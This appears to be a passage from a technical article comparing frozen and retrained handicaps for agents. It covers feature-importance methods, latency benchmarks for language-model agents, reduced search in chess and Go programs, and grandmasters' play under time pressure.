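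In the single-task test, by contrast, about half the loss remained after retraining. The problem is simple enough to calculate whether better training could have reduced that loss further. Li and colleagues give the chance of success for each way of thinking at each level of difficulty, and the best policy is always to use the slowest way that meets the deadline. Averaged over all difficulties, this policy succeeds in 19% of tasks with the tightest deadline and 77% of those with the loosest. If the five deadlines are equally common, as the published results suggest, its overall success rate is 47.4%. The retrained agent's rate was 46.7%, and the test is too small to distinguish the two, so the remaining loss came from having less time rather than from poor training.

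The agent trained on a running clock had also specialized. When Li and colleagues paused the clock, it succeeded in only 46.1% of single tasks, because it still hurried whenever the deadline was close. They trained each kind of agent only once in these simple tests, so another training run might give somewhat different figures, but the gaps of 30 and 42 points are probably too large to be explained by that variation.

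### The dispute over feature importance

Researchers who study image classifiers and statistical models face the same choice. To find out how much a model depends on one of its inputs, called a feature, they can corrupt the feature and test the existing model, or they can train a new model without the feature.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) argued for retraining in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They wanted to judge methods that mark which pixels of a picture matter most to a classifier. The usual test was to blank out the marked pixels and measure how far the classifier's accuracy fell. But a picture full of blanked-out pixels is unlike anything the classifier trained on, so accuracy may fall for that reason alone.

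They showed how large this effect can be by blanking out a random 90% of the pixels in a standard set of photographs. Accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new classifiers trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Retraining reduced the drop from 76 points to 13.

Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain, which blanks out the marked pixels in both the training and test pictures and trains a new classifier from scratch. If accuracy still falls sharply, the pixels probably held information that the classifier needed. They acknowledge that the new classifier is a different model from the one under study. Accuracy may also stay high because other pixels contain the same information.

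Much of the argument about statistical models concerns permutation, which shuffles one feature's values among the cases without changing the model. Hooker and Mentch (2019) object in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that shuffling creates impossible cases. (This is Giles Hooker; Sara Hooker is the lead author of the pixel study.) For example, if a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy produces pregnant men, and the model's predictions for them are guesswork.

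Hooker and Mentch tested this on simulated data in which they knew how much each feature mattered. When two features were closely related, permutation ranked them above three others that mattered just as much. This happened with random forests and neural networks but not with linear models, which give sensible predictions even for unlikely combinations of feature values. A handicapped agent may go wrong in the same way because it meets combinations of events that never occurred in training.

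Song, Cha and Seo (2023) criticise retraining in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They blanked out half of each picture in a set of bird photographs and retrained the classifier. Its accuracy was 71% when they removed scattered pixels at random, but 28% when they removed a single random rectangle of the same total area. Neither choice depended on what the original classifier used, yet remove-and-retrain would rate the rectangle as a far better guide to the important pixels. A new classifier can fill in scattered gaps from neighbouring pixels, whereas a rectangle may hide the whole bird.

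The same bias gives blurred maps higher scores. Song and colleagues blurred the maps that various methods had produced, and the blurred versions scored better in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring can't add any information about the classifier. A good score may therefore depend more on what photographs are like than on how the model works.

Handicapping a frozen agent shows what its own play relies on, while retraining it with the handicap helps show what the game requires. This difference largely explains why the two approaches give different results. Suppose a model that predicts ice on a road receives readings from two thermometers that always agree, but uses only the first. Shuffling the first thermometer's readings ruins the predictions because this model relies on them. Removing that thermometer and retraining does no harm because the new model uses the second, which shows that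 the task doesn't require the first.

Recent work on statistical models distinguishes the two more carefully. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes leave-one-covariate-out, a standard method that refits a model without one feature, as a comparison between two fitted models. With enough data and a good enough learning method, this comparison measures how much the feature improves on predictions made from the other features alone. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) argues that permutation does not properly measure importance in this sense.

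Refitting takes more computation, as *xplainfi* (2026) notes, and its results are less stable. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) tested a useless feature that was closely related to the useful ones. Refitting without it often gave it some importance because the two models differed by chance, while permutation gave it none because the fitted model had learned to ignore it. Retrained agents are likely to vary in the same way, so a small gain from retraining means little unless several training runs show it.

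Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose a compromise: they keep the model unchanged but alter a feature only in ways that fit the rest of the case. One of their methods predicts the feature from the others and shuffles only the prediction errors. This keeps the altered cases close to real ones, but the method measures only what the feature adds beyond the others.

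A researcher could similarly keep the handicap within the conditions the agent met in training. If the agent trained with a network delay that varied between 0 and 100 milliseconds, a constant delay of 80 milliseconds would be familiar, so a fall in its win rate would be hard to blame on lack of practice. A delay of 500 milliseconds would still require retraining.

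## How much delay can language-model agents tolerate?

Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that an agent's tolerance for delay depends mainly on how quickly a good decision goes out of date. In a shooting game, one extra second of delay nearly halved a language-model agent's score. In a cooking game, a model that usually takes about three seconds to respond did equally well whether or not the game waited for it.

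### One model at four delays

In the cleanest test, Wang and colleagues delayed the model Qwen 3.5 27B by up to three seconds in their shooter game, ROAR. The model played each of four levels with 20 random seeds at every delay. In two levels, agents collect coins while automatic turrets shoot at them. In the other two, they fight opponents, which in this test were simple rule-based bots. Scores range from 0 to 1.

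| Added delay | Average score | Shots that hit | Average kills | Turret attacks that hit the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game paused | 0.37 | 32% | 0.70 | 47% |
| 0 ms | 0.33 | 27% | 0.63 | 57% |
| 250 ms | 0.29 | 25% | 0.48 | 60% |
| 1,000 ms | 0.18 | 14% | 0.08 | 72% |
| 3,000 ms | 0.12 | 7% | 0.00 | 86% |

With 250 milliseconds of added delay, the agent's score fell from 0.33 to 0.29, which could be chance. But its kills fell from 0.63 to 0.48, about four times the standard error of the difference, so it was already fighting worse. With a full second of added delay, it made almost no kills.

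The delay made the agent less accurate, but kills fell much further than accuracy because the agent also acted less often. With one second added, it had a new action for only 20% of game steps instead of 74%, and its kills fell to about an eighth. If it fired with the same share of its actions with and without the delay, its hits fell to about a seventh. By this estimate, acting less often alone would have cut hits to 27%, and worse aim alone would have cut them to 52%.

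The estimate can't cleanly separate the two effects, because an agent that acts rarely also takes longer to line up a shot and is still looking at an old picture when it fires.

With the longest added delay, three seconds, the agent's average score was 0.12, twice the 0.06 of a policy that picks its actions at random, but this comparison overstates the agent's skill. In the levels with opponents, a player can earn up to 0.25 just by surviving. The delayed agent killed nobody, so its 0.16 in each of these levels came entirely from surviving. The random policy also killed nobody and scored 0.11, though against a different mix of opponents.

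More than half of the remaining gap comes from the single-agent level, where the slowed model scored 0.14 and the random policy scored 0. That 0.14 is hard to believe. Points on this level come from collecting coins and shooting chickens, at 0.01 per chicken, and the model collected almost no coins. It would have needed to shoot about a dozen chickens, but at its published accuracy and action rate it could have hit only about seven targets in five minutes, so one of these numbers is probably wrong.

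Dodging is a better comparison because both players faced the same turrets. When a turret locked on to the agent with the three-second delay, it hit 86% of the time, the same rate as for the random policy, so by this measure the delay left the agent with no useful ability to dodge.

### Who loses most when the game stops waiting?

Wang and colleagues also compared models with the game paused and with it running. The running game advanced every 250 or every 40 milliseconds. The table gives scores from the cooperative level, where a team of four collects coins with no rival agents to complicate the comparison.

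| Player | Typical latency | Paused | 250 ms steps | 40 ms steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1 Pro | 3.2 s | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 s | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 0.3 s | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Qwen-3.5 27B | 0.2 s | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Rule-based bot | almost 0 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Gemini was the best player with the game paused, scoring more than three times as much as Gemma or Qwen. When the game kept running, both of these faster models outscored Gemini, and the bot outscored all three. Gemini's deficit at 250 milliseconds is small enough that it could be due to chance, but at 40 milliseconds Qwen scored nearly three times as much as Gemini.

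Shorter steps hurt the models partly because characters in ROAR stand still whenever no new action is ready. Qwen had a new action ready for 75% of the 250-millisecond steps but only 17% of the 40-millisecond ones.

Results differ in the competitive level, where models fight each other and the last survivor wins. Gemini fell from 0.82 with the game paused to 0.54 at 40 milliseconds, and GPT-5.4 fell from 0.54 to 0.33. Three weaker models gained slightly: Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 0.18 to 0.21, Qwen-3.5 9B from 0.09 to 0.12 and Gemma-4 E4B from 0.07 to 0.11.

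Wang and colleagues explain that these three models scored higher in competition because the stronger models had lost much of their advantage. The three hadn't become better players, since their scores in the cooperative level all dropped to zero. The random policy's competitive score also rose, from 0.09 to 0.12 in a second set of matches, and that policy ignores the game, so it can't have improved. A score against other slowed agents therefore doesn't measure how much delay an agent tolerates.

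Gemma-4 E4B also shows that a fast response isn't enough. It typically answered in 65 milliseconds, well within a 250-millisecond step, yet none of its shots hit anything. Training a copy in the single-agent level with the game paused barely changed its latency but raised its score in the running game from 0 to 0.14, so its main problem had been poor decisions.

### When help takes too long

Developers often improve language-model agents by adding help such as a memory or extra information. Much of this help takes time to use, so its benefit can disappear if the game keeps running while the agent chooses its next move.

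Wang and colleagues replaced the four separate agents of the cooperative level with one model that saw all four views and controlled every character. With Gemini, this raised typical latency from 3.2 to 4.9 seconds. The change improved play most with the game paused, less at 250 milliseconds, and little or not at all at 40 milliseconds.

They also put models into an agent framework, software that keeps a memory of past events and lets the model reason in several rounds before acting. With the framework, Gemini's latency rose to 5.9 seconds. The framework helped when the game was paused, made little difference at 250 milliseconds and hurt performance at 40 milliseconds.

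The same framework helped the much faster Qwen-3.5 9B, raising its score from 0.06 to 0.13 with the game paused and from 0 to 0.05 at 250 milliseconds. Latency nearly doubled here too, but only from 97 to 186 milliseconds, so a typical answer still arrived within one game step.

The effect of delay on the benefit of extra inputs is less certain. Adding depth and sound to Gemini's pictures and text raised its cooperative score from 0.78 to 0.85 with the game paused, but only from 0.13 to 0.14 with a 250-millisecond delay. The gain in the paused game is within the margin of error, so the extra inputs may have helped little even without a delay.

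Removing the images had a much clearer effect. With text alone, Gemini responded in 1.5 seconds instead of 3.0, but its average over the cooperative and single-agent levels at 250 milliseconds fell from 0.18 to 0.12, so here the images helped more than the added delay hurt.

### RealtimeBench and Realtime-Bench

Two benchmarks from 2026 have almost the same name. RealtimeBench is the collection of six text-based games in *The World Won't Wait*. Realtime-Bench, with a hyphen, is a set of 20 games and 30 web tasks that models play from screenshots.

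In RealtimeBench, GPT-6.1-sol usually beat Jev when the games paused but hardly scored when they kept running. Its average response took 19.0 seconds, compared with 0.52 seconds for Jev. In Snake, 19 seconds is about 28 moves. GPT-6.1-sol's score there amounts to one piece of food in ten games, while Jev ate about 13 per game.

Jev is a decision model, which chooses from a list of options instead of writing out an answer. All ten decision models in the test averaged less than a second per response, but their scores ranged from 1.65 to 16.62. The fastest, at a quarter of a second, scored 7.42. The two with the highest scores took 0.65 and 0.82 seconds and were among the three slowest. Among models this fast, the quality of their choices seems to have mattered more than a few hundred milliseconds of delay.

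*The World Won't Wait* also describes a way to use a slow model's knowledge without waiting for it. Between games, GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures, tested corrections in paused games and wrote instructions for Jev. Jev then played alone, and its average score rose from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six games. GPT-6.1-sol could hardly score in the games itself, but it evidently understood them well enough to help a faster player.

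*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 models on tasks such as winning an online auction before bidding closes or steering a snake to five apples. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 44% of the tasks in its best run in real time, but only 36% in all three of its attempts.

GPT-6 Astra took about four seconds per decision with high reasoning effort, while Jev took 0.47 seconds and completed 12% of the tasks. The comparison is unfair to Jev, which can't take screenshots and so attempted only the web tasks. Its percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks only if they are out of all 50, so the 20 games it skipped probably count as failures. If so, it completed 20% of the web tasks.

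Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash could often work out what to do, but not in time to do it. With high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of tasks when the clock stopped for it and 14% when the clock kept running. Gemini 3.8 Flash's completion rate fell from 70% to 24%.

More reasoning reliably helped only when the clock was paused, where it raised the success of all six models in that comparison. With the clock running, nine models played at both low and high reasoning effort. Six did worse at high effort, and the other three improved by less than 1.5 percentage points.

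Actual delay depends on the hardware and the network as well as the model. To remove that influence, Tang and colleagues also used a token clock, which charges a model for the text it produces. If a model generates *n* tokens before acting, its action takes effect after a delay of

$$\Delta t = \frac{n}{\kappa}$$

where κ is the number of tokens that count as one second. At 64 tokens per second, an answer of 640 tokens takes effect ten seconds after the model saw the screen, however fast the computer was. The table gives success rates at low reasoning effort. A lower rate makes each token cost more time.

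| Model | 32 tokens per second | 64 | 128 | No time charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30% | 44% | 56% | 62% |
| Kimi-K3 | 22% | 24% | 58% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26% | 34% | 32% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 54% | 58% | 60% |

Each setting had only 50 tasks, so small differences are probably noise, but the contrast between models is clear. Kimi-K3 lost most of its success between 128 and 64 tokens per second, while Gemini's success rate hardly changed, possibly because it wrote short answers at low effort.

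The token clock can make a model look more tolerant of delay than it is in practice. At the same low effort, Gemini completed about 27% of tasks in real time, half its rate even on the strictest token clock. Its decisions took 2.7 seconds on average, and the token clock doesn't count the part of that time spent reading screenshots and sending data over the network.

Delay also doesn't explain every failure. Tang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra label 2,326 failed attempts by their main cause. It attributed 19% to thinking for too long, 9% to missing a change on the screen and 13% to acting when the agent should have waited, or the reverse. Most of the rest were unfinished attempts or mistakes such as clicking in the wrong place. The labels are one model's judgement, and slow responses may also have caused some of the unfinished attempts.

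### How much time does an agent need to think?

In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave agents less and less time between game steps. Their test environment, Real-Time Reasoning Gym, contains versions of Freeway (crossing a busy road), Snake and the cooking game Overcooked. Each game advanced one step after the agent produced a set number of tokens, which they lowered from 32,000 to 4,000 across tests.

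The experiment compared three agents. A planning agent used DeepSeek R1 to think at length and then carry out a series of moves. A reactive agent used DeepSeek V3 to choose one move per step, with at most 4,000 tokens per move. A third agent, AgileThinker, ran both models at once and let V3 read R1's unfinished reasoning. Each agent played 32 times at every setting.

As the time per step shrank, the planning agent's average score fell from 0.92 to 0.05. In Snake, for example, the snake kept moving straight ahead while the agent planned, so the finished plan began from a position the snake had already left. AgileThinker's average score fell less, from 0.90 to 0.58.

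The reactive agent scored about the same at every speed because it always finished in time. But it didn't look far enough ahead to handle harder games. As difficulty increased at a fixed speed, its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

Forcing R1, the planning model, to act when it reached its token limit didn't work either. It scored 0.01, compared with 0.39 for the reactive agent. R1 made useful moves mainly when its reasoning fit within the limit, and cutting it off usually left it without a move.

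The planning agent's performance collapsed even though these games were slow. At Realtime-Bench's 64 tokens per second, even the tightest limit of 4,000 tokens would allow about a minute per step, which is far slower than a person would play Snake.

Thinking time also matters outside games. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of agents that act as assistants on a simulated phone with messages, a calendar and other apps. The simulated clock keeps running while the agent thinks. In one task, the agent has to ask colleagues who will order a cab, then order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes.

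Meta's *ARE* (2025) compares two ways of running that clock on the tasks with deadlines. In the normal mode, each response takes as much simulated time as the model took to produce it. In the "instant" mode, every action takes one second, however long the model took. Switching from normal to instant mode therefore works like a handicap in reverse, since it removes most of the delay without changing the model.

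Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate rose from 8.2% in the normal mode to 26.7% in the instant one. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting rose from 0% to 34.4%, so its thinking time alone was enough to make it fail every task. In the normal mode, it did slightly better with less reasoning, scoring 2.3% on the low setting and 5.2% on the minimal one. Across all the Gaia2 tasks, most of which have no such deadlines, GPT-5 did better with more reasoning, scoring 42.1% on the highest setting and 18.2% on the minimal one.

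A few seconds per response can be too slow even when the deadline is minutes away, because an assistant has to take many actions in a row. A task that needs 20 actions at nine seconds each takes three minutes. Delay wasn't the only problem, since GPT-5 still failed about two thirds of the tasks in the instant mode. According to *ARE*, some of the tasks require several actions at nearly the same moment, which the standard agent software can't manage because it carries out one action at a time.

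### Buying speed with accuracy

Developers can often make an agent faster by accepting worse decisions. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied this trade-off by compressing language models that played the fighting game Street Fighter and traded shares in a simulation.

A language model usually stores each parameter as a 16-bit number. Storing and multiplying parameters with 8 bits is faster and usually reduces accuracy only slightly, while using 4 bits is faster still but can ruin the model. Kang and colleagues therefore used 4 bits only in the layers where this did the least harm and 8 bits in the rest. They varied the share of 4-bit layers to get different speeds. Their results show how speed and decision quality trade off, but not for a frozen agent, because compression changes the network itself.

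In Street Fighter, compressed versions of the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 fought the 16-bit version, which took 349 milliseconds per response.

| Layers at 4 bits | Latency | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 222 ms | 72.5% |
| 20% | 207 ms | 77.5% |
| 30% | 200 ms | 80.0% |
| 40% | 192 ms | 62.5% |
| 60% | 178 ms | 12.5% |
| 80% | 153 ms | 0% |

The first row is the best evidence that speed itself wins fights. The 8-bit model should make nearly the same decisions as its opponent, but 127 milliseconds sooner, and it won 72.5% of the time, a lead of about 168 Elo points.

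The win rate then peaked at 80% with a delay of 200 milliseconds and later fell to 12.5%. Kang and colleagues played 40 matches between each pair of models, so the difference between 72.5% and 80% is only three wins and could easily be chance. The exact position of the peak is therefore uncertain, but the fall to 12.5% is far too large to be chance.

The peak occurs partly because a character needs about 200 milliseconds to complete each action, so the game can't use responses that arrive faster than this. Once responses are that fast, more compression only makes the decisions worse.

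The best response time was different in trading, where faster traders got better prices but a bad trade lost money. A model with 14 billion parameters made 23.1% in a day when it responded in 801 milliseconds, and 26.5%, the highest profit, at 713. At 623 milliseconds, where compression had damaged its judgement, it made 12.9%. A 7-billion-parameter model responded in 394 milliseconds and lost 12.9%. The simulation covered one day of trading in two shares, so the exact profits mean little, but the smaller model's speed clearly didn't make up for its bad decisions.

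### Why no limit in milliseconds carries over between games

Wang and colleagues ran Gemini-3.1 Pro in three cooperative games, using 20 random seeds for each, first with the game paused during decisions and then with a new step every 40 milliseconds. The model's success rate fell from 70% to 5% in ROAR. In TeamCraft, a building game, it fell from 45% to 40%, a difference of one run in 20. In TDW-Cook, a cooking game, it stayed at 55%.

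All three games used the same model and step length, so no single limit on delay, in milliseconds or in game steps, would have predicted these results. The games differ in how long a decision remains useful. An opponent can leave an agent's sights in a fraction of a second, whereas a pan on a cooker is still there when a slow answer arrives.

How much delay matters also depends on the opponent's speed. A latency of 222 milliseconds was an advantage in Street Fighter because the opponent took 349, but it would probably have been a disadvantage against an equally good model that took 200. The way the agent controls the game matters too. In RealtimeBench's bird game, where a model can schedule several wing flaps in advance, scores held up fairly well when the researchers moderately increased the speed. *The World Won't Wait* suggests that planning ahead may be the reason, though nobody tested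 this separately.

A delay of a few seconds can be too long for one part of a benchmark and acceptable for another. Tang and colleagues asked 27 people to try the tasks in Realtime-Bench. In the games, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average and succeeded 72.0% of the time, while the agents acted every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds and the best agent succeeded 31.7% of the time. On the web tasks, people succeeded 7.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52.2% of the time. Those tasks also have deadlines, but much of the time goes to reading unfamiliar rules, which the agents did faster than people.

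## What happens in chess and Go when thinking time or move quality is cut?

In chess and Go, the position doesn't change while a player thinks, so a slow reply does no harm unless the clock runs out. Researchers therefore handicap a program by making it look ahead less or by replacing some of its moves with worse ones. A moderate cut in this search may do little harm. One 2026 chess program lost only 137 Elo points when it searched a tenth as much, but 1,593 when it didn't search at all. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, was 2,130 points weaker without search.

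### How a network and a search choose a move

AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes in the board and returns a probability for each possible move, along with a value, which estimates how likely the current player is to win. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how the program improves on these estimates with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible continuations of the game.

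Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search hasn't examined yet. The network evaluates that position, and the program averages the result into its estimate for every move along the line. At each step, the simulation follows the move with the highest

$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

Here *Q* is the move's average value so far, *P* is the network's probability for it, *N* is the number of times the search has visited the position, and *n* is the number of times it has tried the move. The constant *c* controls how much the search explores.

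Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times, trying the network's top-rated move, A (*P* = 0.6), 90 times and another move, B (*P* = 0.1), nine times. On a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, A has averaged 0.1 and B 0.3. With *c* at 1.5, A scores 0.20 and B 0.45, so the next simulation tries B. If B keeps doing well, it will overtake A in visits, and in serious play the program chooses the move with the most visits.

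The number of simulations is a setting in the program around the network, so a researcher can lower it without retraining anything. With no simulations, the program plays the move the network gives the highest probability.

### AlphaGo Zero without its search

Silver and colleagues entered the network alone in a tournament with several versions of AlphaGo, each of which had five seconds per move.

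| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

The network alone was rated only 89 Elo points below AlphaGo Fan, which searched using 176 graphics processors. At that gap, the network should win about 37% of games between them. Silver (2016) reported that the first AlphaGo's networks matched the best search programs of the time without looking ahead.

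Against the full AlphaGo Zero, the network alone, without search, should win about one game in 211,000. No one could check that figure by playing the two against each other, so the estimate depends on games against players of intermediate strength and on the Elo formula holding across that range.

The 2,130-point difference between playing with and without search reflects judgement as well as calculation. The player without search used only the network's move probabilities, so removing search also removed the value estimates. And since each simulation ends with the network evaluating a position, more search also means more judgement. The 3,055 rating of the player without search doesn't show how much judgement contributes, because the zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary.

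In another experiment, Silver and colleagues kept the search and changed the network. They trained four network designs on the same games and gave each five seconds per move. Switching to a more modern type of network added over 600 Elo points, and combining the move probabilities and the value in a single network added about 600 more, partly because computation was faster. Even so, search depends heavily on the quality of the network, so the contributions of search and the network don't simply add up.

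### What each cut in search costs

Measuring strength at several search budgets is more informative than only comparing play with and without search. Braun (2026) did this in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* for a small chess network trained in two and a half days, changing only the number of search simulations per move.

| Searches per move | Elo rating | Loss from the row above |
|---|---|---|
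| 100,000 | 3,251 | |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 137 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 189 |
| 100 | 2,456 | 469 |
| None | 1,658 | 798 |

An agent whose budget is cut from 100,000 searches to 10,000 should still score about 31% against the stronger version. The later cuts show that search matters, but a researcher who stopped after this one might conclude that it hardly does.

At each budget, the program played 100 games against each of two versions of Stockfish 13, a strong chess engine, which Braun limited to a fixed number of positions per move. The table's ratings use whichever opponent gave the closer match. Using the other opponent changes some ratings by over 100 points, but each successive cut still lowers the rating by more than the one before.

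Braun counted searches instead of seconds so that a faster computer would finish sooner without playing better. With the larger search budgets, the program also ran up to 16 searches at once to save time. Searches that run together can't use each other's results, so the program might have played somewhat better if it had run 100,000 searches one after another.

Braun also trained a network with about a thirteenth as many parameters. With 100,000 searches per move, it reached 2,873, roughly the level the larger network reached with 1,000. The small network therefore needed about 100 times as many searches to make up for its weaker judgement, although each search should take less time.

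In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) found a similar trade-off between training and search in Hex, a game where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained many agents with a search of 64 positions per move, then tested some of them with searches of 1 to 512 positions. As the number of positions increased, each agent's rating rose slowly, then steeply, then slowly again.

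Across the agents, ten times as much computing power in training had about the same effect as 15 times as much search during play. An agent with ten times the training could therefore search four positions per move and play about as well as another that searched 64. On the steep part of Jones's curve, ten times the training added about 500 Elo points, so a fifteenfold cut in search would lower an agent's rating by about the same amount.

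### Is a network trained with search at a disadvantage without it?

The frozen result is a lower bound here too, because these networks learned to play with search. To replace the current best network during AlphaGo Zero's training, a new version had to win more than 55% of 400 games against it, with both sides using 1,600 simulations per move. A version that played better without search but worse with it would have failed.

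The network was better prepared than the Capture the Flag agents whose tags stopped working, though, because training had adjusted its move probabilities to predict which moves the search would choose.

Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, give two reasons why this practice may not be enough. First, a search spreads its visits over several moves worth examining, so copying those visits isn't the same as learning which single move is best when there will be no search. Second, the training games come from play with search, and the network on its own makes different mistakes and reaches different positions.

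They tested how much this matters with a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learns similarly to AlphaGo Zero. Its rating without search was 2,374. They retrained it on games it played against itself without search, and the best version gained about 17 Elo points, with a margin of error of about eight. In 1,000 games against the original, that version won 361, drew 318 and lost 321.

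The gain is tiny compared with what search added to Braun's program. It may be an overestimate, since it comes from the best of many versions that Miłosz and colleagues tried. But they retrained the network for only 2,000 steps and penalised it for moving away from its original probabilities, so a longer run or a weaker penalty might recover more. They also didn't measure the same network with search, so their results don't show what share of the strength lost without search was recovered by retraining.

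Miłosz and colleagues trained another version only on chess puzzles. Its accuracy on a set of 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but in full games it was 258 Elo points weaker than the original. A researcher who used it as the retrained comparison would badly underestimate how well a network can play without search.

Leela still does some calculation when its search is turned off. Miłosz and colleagues cite evidence that its networks have learned to look ahead within a single evaluation. Without search, the original network solved 99.9% of puzzles with checkmate in one move, 77% with checkmate in four and 58% with checkmate in five. Longer puzzles also give it more chances to fail, since one bad move counts as a failure. In 71% of its failures on ordinary puzzles, it ranked the right move second, and even a short search would probably have examined that move.

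Reducing the search is a gentler test than removing it. Braun's network trained with 300 to 600 searches per move, so playing with 100 was fairly close to its training conditions. But the search itself may still need adjusting. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) compared several search methods in chess and small-board Go, with the same networks for all methods and the same settings at every search budget. The paper recommends tuning each method for its budget. A researcher who cuts the budget and keeps the old settings may therefore blame the shorter search for a drop in strength that new settings would reduce, even without retraining the network.

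### Mixing good moves with random ones

An experimenter can also weaken a program without reducing its search, by replacing some of its moves. Tom Murphy VII did this in *Elo World*, a paper on weak chess engines in *A Record of the Proceedings of SIGBOVIK 2019*, from a humorous computer science conference. He mixed Stockfish's moves with random legal ones in set proportions, which gave him a series of players between full strength and random play.

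In one tournament, purely random play was rated about 477 and Stockfish about 2,708, according to the online discussion *chess elo of random play*. These ratings are rough. Stockfish's is lower than those of some human grandmasters, and the person who started the discussion had estimated 150 to 300 for random play from another program's training curve. With a gap of 2,231 points, the random player should score about once in 380,000 games, which is hard to measure directly. Adding players of intermediate strength helps, because each one can play opponents it has a real chance of beating.

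The mixing works like the random substitution of actions in a video game, but each substitution matters far more. At 5%, a program that makes 40 moves in a game plays two random ones on average. The chance that it plays none is

$$0.95^{40} \approx 12.9\%$$

It plays exactly one in 27% of games, exactly two in 28% and three or more in 32%.

One random move can lose the game because the opponent replies before the program can correct it. A random move may leave the queen where the opponent can take it, or fail to answer a threat of checkmate. In Capture the Flag, an agent that turns the wrong way can turn back 67 milliseconds later.

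If a share *q* of random moves lose the game against an opponent who always takes advantage, the chance of at least one losing move in 40 is

$$1-(1-0.05\,q)^{40}$$

This is about 40% when *q* is a quarter and about 64% when *q* is a half. The true share depends on the position and the opponent. A beginner may not notice the free queen, and a program that is already far ahead may win without the queen.

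A single Elo rating may also be a poor description of an engine weakened by random moves. If the engine loses 40% of its games through those moves and plays like Stockfish in the rest, it might score about as well against a grandmaster as against a good club player, because both would punish its blunders and neither could match its other moves. The Elo formula would predict very different scores. A program with less search is a better model of a weaker player if its errors are smaller and more evenly spread.

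### What happens to human masters in a hurry?

Psychologists have put chess masters under time pressure to separate fast recognition from slow calculation. If masters win mainly by recognising familiar patterns, they should still play well with little time. The best-known studies have conflicting results on how well they do.

Gobet describes the dispute in a 2003 reply to critics, *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*. In 1996, Gobet and Herbert Simon studied matches in which world champion Garry Kasparov played four to eight members of a national team at once, which left him much less time per game than each opponent. They judged that his play was only slightly worse and took this as evidence that recognition dominates. With four more matches added, Kasparov's median performance was 2,682 Elo, still the level of a top grandmaster.

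Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst objected that the 1996 paper didn't report how much Kasparov's results varied. Gobet replied that the middle half of Kasparov's performances spanned about 200 points, a range wide enough to make a modest drop in performance hard to measure.

Chabris and Hearst compared grandmasters' rapid and blindfold games, from six years of a tournament in Monaco, with slower, classical games between the same players. In the blindfold games, players couldn't see the board. A computer program counted blunders, which were generally moves at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's own choice.

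| Type of game | Average time per move | Blunders per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | about 3 minutes | 5.02 |
| Rapid | under 30 seconds | 6.85 |
| Rapid and blindfold | about the same as rapid | 7.63 |

The difference between classical and rapid games was statistically significant, but the difference between rapid and blindfold games was not. Chabris and Hearst called the harm from faster play "definite and substantial" and concluded that looking ahead matters more than the recognition theory implied. They also thought masters need both abilities and that arguing over which one dominates might be fruitless.

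Gobet drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. Grandmasters had less than a sixth of the thinking time but blundered only 36.5% more often. In a 40-move game, that is an increase from about one blunder every five games to a little more than one every four. He argued that if calculation were the key to their strength, such a large cut in time should have caused more blunders.

Gobet also questioned the measurements. The statistical test assumed that blunders were independent, but one blunder can lead to another, and a few players may have made most of them. Counting only large errors misses the small ones, which he thinks decide more games at this level. Rapid play could therefore have weakened the grandmasters more than the blunder count suggests.

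Braun's curve shows that a small loss from less thinking time is weak evidence against the importance of calculation. His program lost little when he cut its search to a tenth of the highest budget, although most of its strength depended on search. But people examine far fewer positions than the program did at that budget. If their curve had the same shape, they would be on the steep part, where a sixfold cut should hurt badly, so a small loss would favour Gobet. The comparison is loose, since people don't search the way the program does.

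Unlike a frozen network, grandmasters can practise fast chess for years and adapt their play to it, which may partly explain why their blunders increased only slightly. Chabris and Hearst acknowledged that the grandmasters may also have chosen safer positions when they couldn't see the board.

A shorter clock also reduces more than calculation. In the theory that Gobet defends, players recognise patterns in each position they imagine, so less time reduces both recognition and search. The same difficulty arises with AlphaGo Zero because each simulation uses the network's output, so cutting simulations reduces the network's contribution as well as the search.

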